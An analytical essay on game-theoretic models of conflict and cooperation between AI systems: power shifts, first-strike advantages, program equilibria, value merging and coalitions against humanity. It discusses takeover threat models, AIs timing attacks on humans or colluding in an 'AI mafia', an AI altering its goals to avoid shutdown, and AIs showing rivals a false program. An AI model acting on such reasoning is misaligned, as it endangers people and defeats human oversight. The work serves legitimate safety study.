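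An improvement may also make a conflict less terrible without preventing it. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, one AI demands half of the influence over a successor's values, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it does not get its way. The two could keep their demands but agree that, if the demands clash, both will try to take over without using doomsday devices.

Later work has found improvements in more situations. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let players choose moves in a symbolic game and commit to actions and payments that depend on the result. In one version of Chicken, this moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so a crash is worth −2 to each player instead of −9. The players' choices have the same structure as before, so neither has to predict who would have won. In randomly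 generated games, allowing payments made improvements substantially larger and more common.

All these methods depend on binding agreements, and the commitments that make a clash likely can also prevent such agreements. If A has already committed, without exception, to fight unless it gets 65 units, it can no longer agree to a lottery instead. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early AIs or their developers might rule them out by accident. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) outlines tests for whether current models endorse commitments of this kind.

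## Conflict caused by power shifts and the advantage of striking first

Two AIs that know each other's exact strength and make no rash commitments can still fight over the data centre because one is improving faster. The slower AI may get good terms today, but its rival will want new terms once it has grown stronger. This is another commitment problem, like the one that could stop two AIs from settling a dispute by lottery.

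### A deal that would not last

Suppose the data centre yields one unit of resources in each of two periods. A and B can divide each period's unit or fight over it. The winner of a fight takes everything from then on, and fighting reduces each side's total by 0.1. A has an 80% chance of winning a fight in the first period but only a 20% chance in the second. Both AIs know all of this.

1. If A attacks now, it can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 units. B can expect 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3.
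2. If A waits, the most B can offer it in the first period is the whole unit.
3. In the second period, A could expect only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from a fight, so B can offer it 0.1 and A will accept.
4. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to A, and A attacks.

After the fight the two have 1.8 units between them instead of 2. Both would have done better with a binding deal that gave A 0.8 in each period, with 1.6 in total for A and 0.4 for B. But in the second period, that deal would leave B with 0.2 when it could expect 0.7 from fighting, so A knows that B would break its promise.

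Step 3 assumes that B dictates the later terms. Even if A were the better bargainer, B would refuse anything below 0.7, so peace would be worth at most 1.3 to A, which is still less than 1.5.

Fearon pointed out that in a war of this kind the declining side attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept, not because it expects its rival to attack later. His main example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but such a deal was "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". Fearon doubted that fear of Russia's growing power caused the war by itself, but thought it made German leaders more willing to risk war.

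Better information does not solve the problem. Powell argued that Britain fought in 1939 because Germany's occupation of what was left of Czechoslovakia had made British leaders more certain that Hitler was an opponent they would rather fight than satisfy. Similarly, an AI that inspected a rival's code and confirmed that the rival was about to double its abilities could have a stronger reason to attack.

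### How large a shift leads to war

Small shifts in power need not lead to an attack in this model. If A's chance of winning fell only from 80% to 70%, A could expect at least 0.6 in the second period. B could also give A the whole first unit, bringing A's total to at least 1.6, more than the 1.5 it expects from attacking. If B dictates the later terms, it can offer A enough to prevent an attack unless A's chance of winning would fall below 60%.

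Powell's general condition compares two quantities. One is the increase, from one period to the next, in what the rising side could secure by fighting. The other is what peace saves. Leaving aside any discount for delay, bargaining breaks down if

B's war payoff later − B's war payoff now > total resources − (A's war payoff now + B's war payoff now)

In the example, the left side is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and the right side is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, so they fight.

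Powell's model gives a threshold for war between two very patient parties that will deal with each other indefinitely. If fighting would destroy a fraction *d* of what they are dividing, a one-time shift of more than *d*/(1 − *d*) in the chance of winning is enough to cause war. The threshold is 25 percentage points if a fight would destroy a fifth of the resources, but only about 5 points if it would destroy a twentieth.

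War can be avoided if the declining AI cares much less about the future than the present. If A valued second-period resources at less than about 43% of first-period ones, it would take the whole first unit and accept its decline instead of attacking. The problem is therefore worst for AIs with long-term goals, which also have the most reason to gather resources.

Doubt about the shift also makes a preventive attack less likely. If A expects at least 0.7 in the second period unless B pulls ahead, it will wait as long as it thinks the chance of B pulling ahead is less than one-third. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about states. It asks whether the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries if powerful AI gave it a decisive advantage. Such a promise would be hard to make credible if adversaries were very confident that the United States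 would gain the advantage and use it. If they were uncertain, which the paper considers more realistic, measures that made restraint more believable might keep them from starting a preventive war.

A rising power can also limit its own rise to avoid an attack. Fearon noted that it may want to give away some of the sources of its new strength, and that European states sometimes let rivals make compensating gains for this reason. B could let A have enough new chips to keep A's later chance of winning above 60%.

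But giving away chips can also create a commitment problem, because the AIs both want computing power and can fight with it. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands from Finland, and the Finns refused partly because they feared Stalin would use the islands to press for more. Fearon thinks both sides had clearly wished to avoid the war that followed.

Fearon later showed that such demands need not lead to war if small concessions cause only small changes in strength. The weaker side can then concede a little at a time, and at each step it is no worse off than if it had fought. The danger comes from a concession that abruptly changes the odds of winning. An AI can easily hand over chips in small lots, but not the password to a data centre's security system. Goldstein (2025), writing about war between AIs and humans, gives as examples an off-switch and a right to self-improvement.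 Any compromise over either would itself shift power, as would a deal in which the diamond AI let the paperclip AI improve itself a little.

### The advantage of striking first

Power can also shift because one side waits. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Cheating is usually deterred by the threat of punishment in the next round, but that fails here because the victim may already be dead.

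In the original data centre example, A had a 60% chance of winning, each AI would lose 10 units by fighting, and any split that gave A between 50 and 70 of the 100 units was better for both than war. Now suppose A's chance is 75% if it strikes first and 45% if B does. A will hold back only if it gets at least 75 − 10 = 65 units. B has a 55% chance if it strikes first, so it will hold back only if it gets at least 45. These demands add up to 110 units, so no split satisfies both. If A's chance is instead 65% when it strikes first and 55% when B does, the range narrows to 55–65 units for A. In general, no split is self-enforcing if striking first rather than second changes the odds by more than the two sides' combined losses from war.

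Powell showed that the advantage of striking first creates the same problem as a rival's growth. An AI that negotiates today gives up its chance to strike first and hands that chance to its rival. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe this choice as equivalent to a large, rapid power shift. They also object that the theory does not explain how fighting would solve the problem, unless one side destroys the other. If two AIs fought and the loser could rebuild, both would have the same reasons to attack as before.

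An "offensive advantage" can mean something other than better odds for the attacker. If attacking only reduces the attacker's own losses, the bargaining range narrows but does not disappear. Fearon argued that if new weapons make total victory and total defeat more likely, and stalemate less likely, war may become less attractive to parties that care most about survival.

He also doubted that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same military technology until that July. He thought it more plausible that such an advantage narrows the range of possible deals, and so increases the danger from hidden information and from prizes that are hard to divide. The 1914 example may apply less to AIs, because their technology could change within months.

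### Why the balance between AIs could shift quickly

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI systems to gain power over humanity. Their abilities improve fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing power, they sometimes gain an ability suddenly, and they can increasingly help to build better AIs. Two rival AIs might both benefit from all three, and their odds against each other would change only if one grew more powerful faster than the other.

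Differences in growth rates shift the balance of power much sooner when growth is fast. Suppose each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, and A starts out four times as strong as B, which gives A an 80% chance. For A's chance to fall to 20%, B's strength relative to A's must increase 16-fold. If A and B were countries growing by 2% and 6% a year, that would take about 72 years. If they were AIs whose effective strength grew by 50% and 100% a month, it would take less than ten months. Those monthly rates are only an illustration, but a shift that two states could manage over generations might push two AIs into a crisis if it happened within months.

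Copying can shift the balance even faster. A country that wants twice as many soldiers has to recruit and train them, but an AI that gets twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of itself, each with all the original's skills. New chips also tend to arrive in bulk, when a data centre opens or a large order is delivered, and small concessions cannot offset such abrupt jumps in power.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario written for the AI Futures Project, a group that makes forecasts about advanced AI, describes a conflict caused by this kind of shift. Two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. They could gather more resources, but an American AI called Elara-3 has more computing power and would soon leave them far behind, so they provoke an international crisis at once. When the crisis fails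 to escalate into a world war, they offer Elara-3 a deal that leaves it the Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe. The parties begin by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power to stop anyone from becoming powerful enough to break the agreement.

This story shows how a party with a poor chance of victory can still have reason to act now, and how much growth the parties might have to give up to make an agreement safe. It isn't a forecast of how often such deals would hold. Its author thought the deal could plausibly have collapsed, and had it survive largely because that was easier to model.

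An AI can also lose power when its developers replace it. Suppose the next version of the paperclip AI will try to make red paperclips instead of blue ones. For the current version, the successor is a rival that will take over its computers on a known date. The current version's chance of success could fall almost to zero even if no other company has an AI.

A mistaken belief that power is about to shift can also cause conflict. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* warns that if someone believes a rival will soon be able to take over the world, they have an interest in destroying the rival first, even if the AI they fear is impossible to build.

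### titotal's model of early attack

The pseudonymous blogger titotal applied similar reasoning to many AIs at once in the essay *AGI Battle Royale* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human abilities. The essay questions stories in which a misaligned AI spends years quietly gathering power before it attacks humanity. For the sake of argument, titotal assumes that AIs will be single-minded maximisers and asks what each would do about the others.

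In the model, an AI must first defeat humanity and then defeat the other AIs, and every AI has an equal chance in the second fight:

chance of final success = chance of beating humans ÷ number of rival AIs still in the contest, counting itself

Both quantities grow with time, so waiting makes an AI more likely to beat humans but less likely to be the sole survivor. The number of AIs can be an "effective" number, in which strong newcomers count more than weak ones.

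Suppose an AI's chance of beating humans starts at 1% and doubles every year until it reaches 100%, while the number of AIs grows by 50% a year:

| Year | Chance of beating humans | Number of AIs | Chance of final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 8% | 3.4 | 2.4% |
| 6 | 64% | 11.4 | 5.6% |
| 7 | 100% | 17.1 | 5.9% |
| 8 | 100% | 25.6 | 3.9% |

This AI should wait seven years and then attack. A faster plan could be even better. If another method gave it a 50% chance of beating humans in year 3, its chance of final success would be almost 15%.

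With the growth rates swapped, the chance of beating humans grows by 50% a year and the number of AIs doubles. The chance of final success then falls by a quarter every year, so the AI does best to attack immediately, whether it starts with a 10% chance or a 0.001% chance. The essay concludes that an AI that improves slowly should attack sooner than one that improves quickly, even though it will almost certainly lose.

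titotal describes five ways things might go:

- **Fast takeoff.** An AI improves faster than rivals appear. It waits until its chance against humans stops rising, attacks, and then fights the other AIs.
- **Kamikaze attacks.** Rivals appear faster than the AI improves, so AIs make a stream of early and mostly doomed attempts.
- **Slowdown.** An AI holds back the development of new rivals, for example by sabotaging AI companies or by tricking a competitor into a moderately destructive attack that turns people against new AI. In titotal's calculation, acting in year 3 eventually doubles an AI's chance of success from 1% to 2%, while waiting until year 6 is too late to help.
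- **Cooperation.** Several AIs share what they know so that they all improve faster, and destroy any AI that refuses to join. titotal calls this an "AI mafia" and thinks it is probably the worst case for humanity, since a group would be more reliable than one flawed AI.
- **Crabs in a bucket.** If beating humanity would also give the winner control over the other AIs, then whenever one gets close to victory, the rest help humans to stop it. Then the next one tries.

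The cooperation scenario is the essay's version of a common front, and titotal does not expect it to last. Members would improve at different rates, so the slow ones would want to destroy the fast ones early. Some might need humans alive for their own goals. An AI that was trying to win people's trust could also do so by informing on the others. And any member might gain by attacking its allies first, as in this table of each AI's percentage chance of final success:

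| | B attacks | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A attacks** | A 20, B 20 | A 51, B 10 |
| **A waits** | A 10, B 51 | A 50, B 50 |

A does better by attacking, whatever B does. If B waits, A gets 51 by attacking and 50 by waiting. If B attacks, A gets 20 by attacking and 10 by waiting. The same is true for B, so both attack and get 20 each, when they could have had 50 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

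titotal expects rivals to multiply faster than any one AI can improve, and finds this fairly reassuring, because early and clumsy attacks would give people plenty of warning. The essay acknowledges that little of this applies if the first AGI becomes unbeatable within months.

### How well the model holds up

The table shows a prisoner's dilemma only because an AI that betrays a waiting ally gets 51 points instead of 50. In Fearon's terms, each AI must get at least 51 to hold back, so the two together need 102, just 2 more than the 100 available.

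Suppose an attack also reduces the attacker's chance of final success, perhaps because it damages computers the attacker wanted or alerts people to the danger. If it lowers that chance by 2 points, betraying an ally that waits is worth 49 instead of 51, so an AI that expects its ally to wait should wait too. The game now has two stable outcomes, one in which both wait and one in which both attack. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds the same two outcomes in a confrontation between an AGI and human authorities, where either side may strike because it expects the other to.

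A small penalty makes peace possible but not safe. How sure A must be that B will wait depends on the size of the penalty:

| Points an attacker loses | A should wait if B is at least this likely to wait |
|---|---|
| 0 | Never |
| 2 | 89% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 0% |

Fearon thought that states in this position could easily reach the peaceful outcome by talking, since neither wants to attack if the other will not. He cited Powell's argument that rational rivals would not frighten each other into war. That is reasonable when both sides are sure of each other's motives, but with a 2-point penalty, believing there is a 12% chance that the other AI is faulty or has misread the situation would be enough to make A attack. The table supports titotal's view that an alliance of AIs would be fragile, but not the stronger claim that rational members are bound to betray one another.

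The essay also assumes that only one goal can win. According to titotal, a paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser cannot "agree to disagree" and must eventually fight to the death. But the two could divide the universe's resources, as most goals allow. In the payoff table, a fight reduces their combined chance of success from 100 to 40, so they would have much to gain from a settlement.

Without this assumption, AIs would still face pressure to act early, because each new rival reduces the share an AI can expect. But they would no longer need to fight a final battle, and a risk-averse AI would have much less reason to make a kamikaze attack.

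The doomed attacks also depend on the assumption that an AI that never attacks gets nothing. If people or other AIs could reliably offer it even 2% of what it wants, it would do better to accept than to attack with a 1% chance of winning. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 use their 10% chance of victory mainly as leverage for a settlement.

In the essay's comments, one reader cited Fearon to argue for a settlement. An AI that wants red paperclips and one that wants blue paperclips could agree to make purple ones, or to fill 70% of the universe with red ones and 30% with blue. This is a form of value merging, in which AIs hand control to a joint successor that pursues a weighted mix of their goals. Another commenter asked whether hidden information and commitment problems weren't very common. The reply was that they are common among humans because humans can lie about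 what they believe, whereas artificial minds might be able to prove what they believe. Another reader objected that two superpowers cannot simply sign a contract that guarantees world peace, and that each AI would keep scheming for the other's share.

The first reader is right that incompatible goals do not force a fight to the death. But a 70–30 split reflects the balance of power on the day the AIs agree to it. If the blue AI is improving faster than the red AI, it will want a larger share next year, so the red AI has the same reason to attack today as A had in the two-period example. The proposal answers titotal's argument only if the AIs can make the split binding before the balance shifts.

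### Attacking software, data centres and power supplies

An AI gains more by striking first if it can disable its rival in one blow. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) suggests that AI may create more extreme first-strike advantages, for example through cyberattacks that knock out an opponent's control of its nuclear weapons. It also names data centres and chip factories as possible flash points. The paper is about conflict among people. Little has been written about how one AI might attack another, and that work is speculative.

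The most detailed account is a 2025 essay by the pseudonymous A. Nobody, who expects war between AIs to be sudden, total and invisible to humans. The attacker would secretly map its rival's processors, networks and backups, then destroy them all within seconds. Researchers would only see an advanced system stop working for no apparent reason. The essay argues that destroying an AI would take far less effort than exterminating people, who live all over the planet and do not depend on a few buildings.

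The essay raises a serious counterargument to its own case. A capable AI could keep copies in many places, some hidden or offline, so an attacker could rarely be sure of having found them all. In reply, A. Nobody argues that the attacker would wait until it was sure. That weakens the case for a quick strike, because the rival may be growing or spreading out in the meantime.

Keeping copies at separate sites protects an AI much better against physical attacks than against attacks on software the copies share. Suppose a missile or drone attack has a 90% chance of destroying any one site, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. An attacker then has only about a 35% chance of destroying all ten of a rival's sites. But if all ten run the same software, one secret flaw might open every site at once, and the attacker's chance could stay close to 90%. Software attacks therefore seem to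 favour the side that strikes first, at least until AIs run different software at different sites or keep some copies offline.

A software attack could also capture a data centre intact, giving the attacker the chips that its rival lost. Bombing the building would deprive the rival of its chips without giving them to the attacker. When fighting destroys less, a smaller shift in power is enough to cause war, so a software attack that captures chips may be the most dangerous kind for two AIs that are trying to keep the peace.

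To deter a first strike, an AI must be able to retaliate after one. If its data centres are destroyed, it may survive as a file on a hidden disk, but it can do nothing until it finds new chips to run on. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race between states to build superintelligence, describes how nuclear powers tried to remove the incentive for a first strike by prioritising weapons that an enemy could not reliably destroy. An AI would similarly need working computers in enough places to make retaliation likely.

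Cutting off electricity would stop a data centre without destroying its chips, so the victim could recover if it had generators or could repair the lines. It might also harm the attacker. titotal points out that AIs share some weaknesses because they all rely on computers and electricity. Two AIs on the same grid would both lose power if either brought it down, so each has a reason to leave the grid alone until it has its own supply.

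## How AIs might make agreements with each other binding

The paperclip AI and the diamond AI would both gain from agreeing to share the data centre and not attack first, but only if each could rely on the other to keep the agreement. No court can force two states to keep such a promise, but AIs might manage without a court because they are software. One AI could read another's program, two AIs could build a successor that carries out their deal, or an AI could use its own reasoning to predict what a similar AI will choose.

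### Programs that read each other

In titotal's prisoner's dilemma, each AI has a 50% chance of final success if both wait and a 20% chance if both attack. If only one attacks, its chance is 51% and the other's is 10%. If they play only once, neither can punish betrayal later.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player choose a computer program instead of an action. The programs can read each other before they act. Suppose both AIs submit this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, wait. Otherwise, attack." Both programs wait, and each AI gets 50. If A submits anything else, B's program attacks, and A gets at most 20. This pair is a program equilibrium, a set of programs in which no player can do better by switching to a different program.

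Tennenholtz proved that such programs can uphold any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the original data centre example, A could expect 50 of the 100 units from a fight and B could expect 30. If submitting a different program triggers a fight, the right pair of programs can uphold any split that gives A at least 50 units and B at least 30. The theorem doesn't determine which of these splits the AIs should choose, so they could still make incompatible demands.

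Requiring an exact copy also makes cooperation fragile. Adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does (*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, 2016). In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues compared a world of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

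They designed a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove mathematically that the other program will cooperate with it. As long as its logic is sound, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which implies that if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if provable, it can also prove the statement itself.

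1. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If the system can prove it, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.
3. The system can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove the statement.
5. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

The two FairBots can have different code and even use different systems of logic. The result also holds for programs that only search for proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough.

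FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally. Barasz and colleagues considered this a waste, so they designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but it exploits unconditional cooperators, so it would not keep peace with an AI that promised never to attack anyone.

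A program could instead simulate its opponent, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) shows that simulation cannot sustain every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results meant that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents would cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They answered "no, not yet", because their programs exchange code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations.

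### Hidden code and false copies

Real AIs would probably know only part of what a rival's program does. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied a prisoner's dilemma with eight possible programs. Each program gets a clue about which one it is facing, and cooperates if it is confident enough that its opponent is one it would want to cooperate with. Transparency runs from 0, where the clue reveals nothing, to 1, where it identifies the opponent exactly.

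When programs needed 80% confidence to cooperate and the clues were about behaviour, mutual defection was the only stable outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became stable, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that needed only 50% confidence could cooperate at 0.14, while those that needed certainty required full transparency. The sharp threshold depends on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, cooperation still occurred at high transparency, but it didn't begin at a single threshold. If something similar holds for real AIs, a slight improvement in their ability to inspect each other could move them from conflict to cooperation.

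Duclaux and colleagues also proved that this benefit disappears if each player can replace its program with one that looks the same to the other but acts differently. The stable outcomes are then those of the ordinary game, which here means that both attack. The diamond AI could, for example, show its rival a peaceful program and run another. Testing doesn't solve this, because an AI that can tell a test from the real situation can behave peacefully in the test and attack otherwise.

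Neural networks make false copies harder to detect. A network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, and even a rival with all of them might not be able to work out what the AI intended. The forum post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023) compares this to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans.

An AI could avoid some of this difficulty by letting a short, readable program make the decision. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models read and write such programs. They first showed models 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and replaced informative class names, and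 84% of the time when they scrambled all the names in the code.

In a second experiment, agents running the Chinese model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other and revised them over ten rounds. Each program could read its opponent's code. The researchers told some agents to cooperate without exploiting anyone, others to deceive when it paid, and others only to maximise their score. The deceptive agents tried to exploit opponents most often and used feints the most, but they did not do much better than their opponents. After the first round, the programs relied less on reading code, as the agents learned from earlier play instead.

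Visible code did not guarantee that cooperation would win. In a simulated population where successful types became more common, both the cooperative and the deceptive type could persist in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the pure score-maximisers took over.

Newer models can probably read code better than these, but the experiments leave out the harder problem of checking that the program an AI reveals is the one in control. The players could see each other's programs, but not the workings of the models that wrote them. This was enough because the researchers made sure that the submitted programs were the ones that played. If the diamond AI gave a readable program control of its chips, its rival would not have to understand the diamond AI's own workings. But it would have to inspect the diamond AI's hardware to check that the diamond AI could not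 override the program or use other chips it had kept secret.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes having language models interpret each other's strategies directly. This is more practical than searching for proofs, but the interpretation is approximate, so an AI that relies on it loses FairBot's guarantee against exploitation.

### Merging into a joint successor

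In a mailing list message titled *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) argued for value merging by comparing two AIs to two companies that could either trade or merge. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts. A merged company avoids some of this, but it has to keep watching managers and employees whose interests differ from its own. Two AIs could avoid both problems by building a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals and giving it everything they own. They would need to inspect it only while building it, which Dai thought would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI was running.

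Merging would solve the problem of a rival that grows stronger. In the two-period example, A attacked because B would soon be able to break a deal that gave A 0.8 units in each period. If both AIs instead transfer their resources to a successor that spends 80% of them on A's goal in each period, B no longer exists and so cannot break the deal.

The weights would depend on bargaining strength. Suppose the paperclip AI and the diamond AI agree to divide resources in proportion to their chances of winning a fight, and the value of a share to each is its square root. If w is the weight on paperclips, the successor maximises:

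w × √(share for paperclips) + (1 − w) × √(share for diamonds)

The best plan makes the ratio of the two shares equal to the square of the ratio of the two weights. The AIs can therefore start with the split they want and work backwards:

| Paperclip AI's chance of winning | Agreed split, paperclips to diamonds | Weights, paperclips to diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| 60% | 60–40 | 55–45 |
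| 75% | 75–25 | 63–37 |
| 90% | 90–10 | 75–25 |

A goal's weight can differ from its share of the resources. If the AIs chose weights of 60 and 40, the successor would spend about 69% of the resources on paperclips.

Giving the successor a weighted mix of both goals works badly if twice the resources are worth twice as much to each AI. If a unit of resources is equally useful for either goal, the successor spends everything on the goal with the larger weight. With weights of 55 for paperclips and 45 for diamonds, it would make no diamonds, so the diamond AI would refuse to merge. The two AIs could instead build a successor that always spends 60% of its resources on paperclips and 40% on diamonds, or draw lots beforehand to decide which goal it pursues.

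Merging also seems to conflict with one of Bostrom's convergent goals, keeping one's final goals unchanged. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, explain why an AI might make an exception. In their story, the programmers of an AI that makes paperclips are thinking of switching it off. The AI changes its goals to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, because it will make more paperclips that way than if it is switched off. The change helps only if others can at least partly observe the AI's goals.

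The story also shows how such a change could be a trick. The AI later worries that its earlier self secretly installed a mechanism to restore the old goal and then altered its memory, so it uses a lot of computing power to search for that mechanism. If an AI can't be sure that its own change of goal is genuine, a rival would have even more trouble verifying it.

A joint successor could contain the same kind of trap. A commenter on *Constructability*, a post about building AI from plain code, mentions the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers try to hide malicious behaviour in code that looks innocent. If the paperclip AI builds the successor, it may be clever enough to hide a flaw from the diamond AI. Building the successor together would help, but both would still need to trust the machines and tools they used. Either could also keep a copy of itself and some chips out of the merger.

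Dai considered a version in which existing minds replace their own goals with a shared one, perhaps with a trusted third party checking that they have all done so. He noted that the process might stop once only two blocs were left, since no third party would remain.

*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* raises the more basic objection that Dai's proposal is easiest to carry out if each AI has an explicit formula for its goals, but AIs seem increasingly unlikely to have one. Two AIs without such formulas might still train a successor on a weighted average of their judgements about which outcomes are better. But each could exaggerate its preferences to get a better deal, so they would again have to inspect each other's networks.

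Dai thought that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one if these obstacles could be overcome. Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion about powerful AIs in his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that people could not protect themselves by creating many equally powerful AIs with different goals, partly because those AIs would cooperate well enough to act as one. AIs could plausibly do this by merging their values, but the argument is much weaker for AIs that cannot yet verify what they are building.

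### Reasoning from similarity

Two AIs that are similar enough might cooperate without inspecting each other or building anything. Barasz and colleagues trace the idea to an argument Rapoport made in the 1960s. Howard later explained the argument by comparing the players to two good students who get the same answer to the same sum. Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning "superrationality".

Suppose A and B are copies of the same model and face titotal's payoff table. If A is certain that B will make the same choice, A can ignore the cases where only one attacks. A gets 50 if both wait and 20 if both attack, so it should wait.

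A does not need to be certain. Suppose it believes that, whatever it chooses, there is a probability q that B will do the same:

- If A waits, it expects 50q + 10(1 − q).
- If A attacks, it expects 20q + 51(1 − q).

Waiting is better if q is above about 58%, which is a much easier condition to meet than proving what B will do.

The calculation is controversial because it treats A's choice as evidence about B's. If the two decide separately, nothing A does can cause B to wait. An AI that considers only what its actions cause will conclude that attacking is better whatever B does. Decision theorists disagree about which kind of reasoning is right, and nobody can be sure which a future AI would use. Even an AI that accepts the argument still needs to know that its rival accepts it too.

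The two AIs must also face the same problem. They nearly do in the payoff table, where each wants a different product but has the same options and chances. But if A has three times as many chips as B, they may reason the same way and still choose differently. AIs from different companies may also be less alike than they appear.

Similarity is also of limited use for dividing resources. If A and B each expect the other to accept 40 units, they both demand 60 and fight. Barasz and colleagues similarly found that in more complicated games, natural versions of FairBot and PrudentBot turn the original conflict into a bargaining problem but don't solve it.

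### Fighting before verifying

AIs may become able to fight each other before they can examine each other's workings or design a complete successor. Clifton gives this as a reason early AIs might be little better than humans at avoiding conflict.

The time it takes to build a verifiable successor could cause a fight. Suppose A and B agree to merge on terms that give A 60 units and B 40, but A needs three months to build a successor that B can inspect. The work slows A's growth, so A's chance of winning a fight falls from 60% to 40% by the time the successor is ready. B can then expect 50 units from a fight, so it will refuse to merge for less. A can therefore get at most 50 units by waiting, which is what it could expect from attacking at the start. Unless B can bind itself now to the original terms, A has no reason to begin the work.

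So far, AIs seem to be gaining the ability to attack before the ability to verify what other AIs will do. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while Duclaux and colleagues still describe a gap between their toy programs and large neural networks. But AIs are also getting better at verification. The computer-checked version of Duclaux and colleagues' theory has about 159,000 lines and took about two months, and Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it. These proofs are about very simple programs, so they are only a first step towards proving what another AI will do.

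### The same tools and a common front

Agreements that bind AIs to each other need not protect anyone else. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai criticised the economist Robin Hanson's hope that AIs would respect people's property because they would use the same laws to keep the peace among themselves. Dai argued that AIs that could merge would not need laws for that. He added that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it apparently could not merge with one that doesn't. Human control could therefore keep an AI out of a coalition, but could also leave it less competitive than the AIs that joined.

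The tools might help well-behaved AIs more than misaligned ones. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 podcast from The Cognitive Revolution, the researcher known as davidad says that aligned AIs could use formal proofs to establish trust and form a defensive coalition. He expects good AIs to have much in common, while "every rogue AI is rogue in its own way". But misaligned AIs with different goals could use the same proofs. FairBot does not need to share its partner's goals, and AIs with different goals can make a deal by merging.

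titotal expected an alliance of AIs to fall apart because any member might gain by attacking its allies first. If the paperclip AI and the diamond AI could prove that neither would do this, they would have one less reason to fight each other. They could also agree on how to divide the power station before taking it from its human owners, and neither would have to fear that the other would seize it all afterwards.

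## Three-way contests between two AIs and humanity

An AI that joins an attack on humans has to consider what its partner will do once humans are defeated. Suppose that humans have 45 units of strength, the paperclip AI (again called A) has 30 and the diamond AI (B) has 25. Strength here includes chips, power stations, weapons and control of institutions. The two AIs together outweigh humans by 55 to 45, so an attack looks promising, but less so to B, which would be left with a stronger AI if the attack succeeded.

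### Why the weaker AI might refuse

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models politics in societies where no institution can enforce promises. Each member of a group has a fixed amount of power. A coalition with more than half of the group's power can expel everyone else, and those who remain share the resources in proportion to their power. Everyone therefore wants to be in the final coalition and wants it to be as small as possible.

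A coalition lasts only if no part of it could expel the rest and then last itself. This definition may look circular, but it works if we start with the smallest coalitions:

1. A single party lasts, because nobody is left to expel it.
2. Two parties of unequal strength do not last, because the stronger one expels the weaker.
3. Three unequal parties last if none is stronger than the other two combined. Any two could expel the third, but that pair would not last, so its weaker member refuses to join.

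In our example, every possible alliance fails at the last step:

| Alliance | Strength against the third party | What happens next | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 55 against 45 | A expels B | B |
| Humans and A | 75 against 25 | Humans expel A | A |
| Humans and B | 70 against 30 | Humans expel B | B |

In the model, all three survive, even though each would take everything if it could. Humans are safe because B cannot trust A, and B is safe because A cannot trust humans. The model distinguishes humans from AIs only by their strength.

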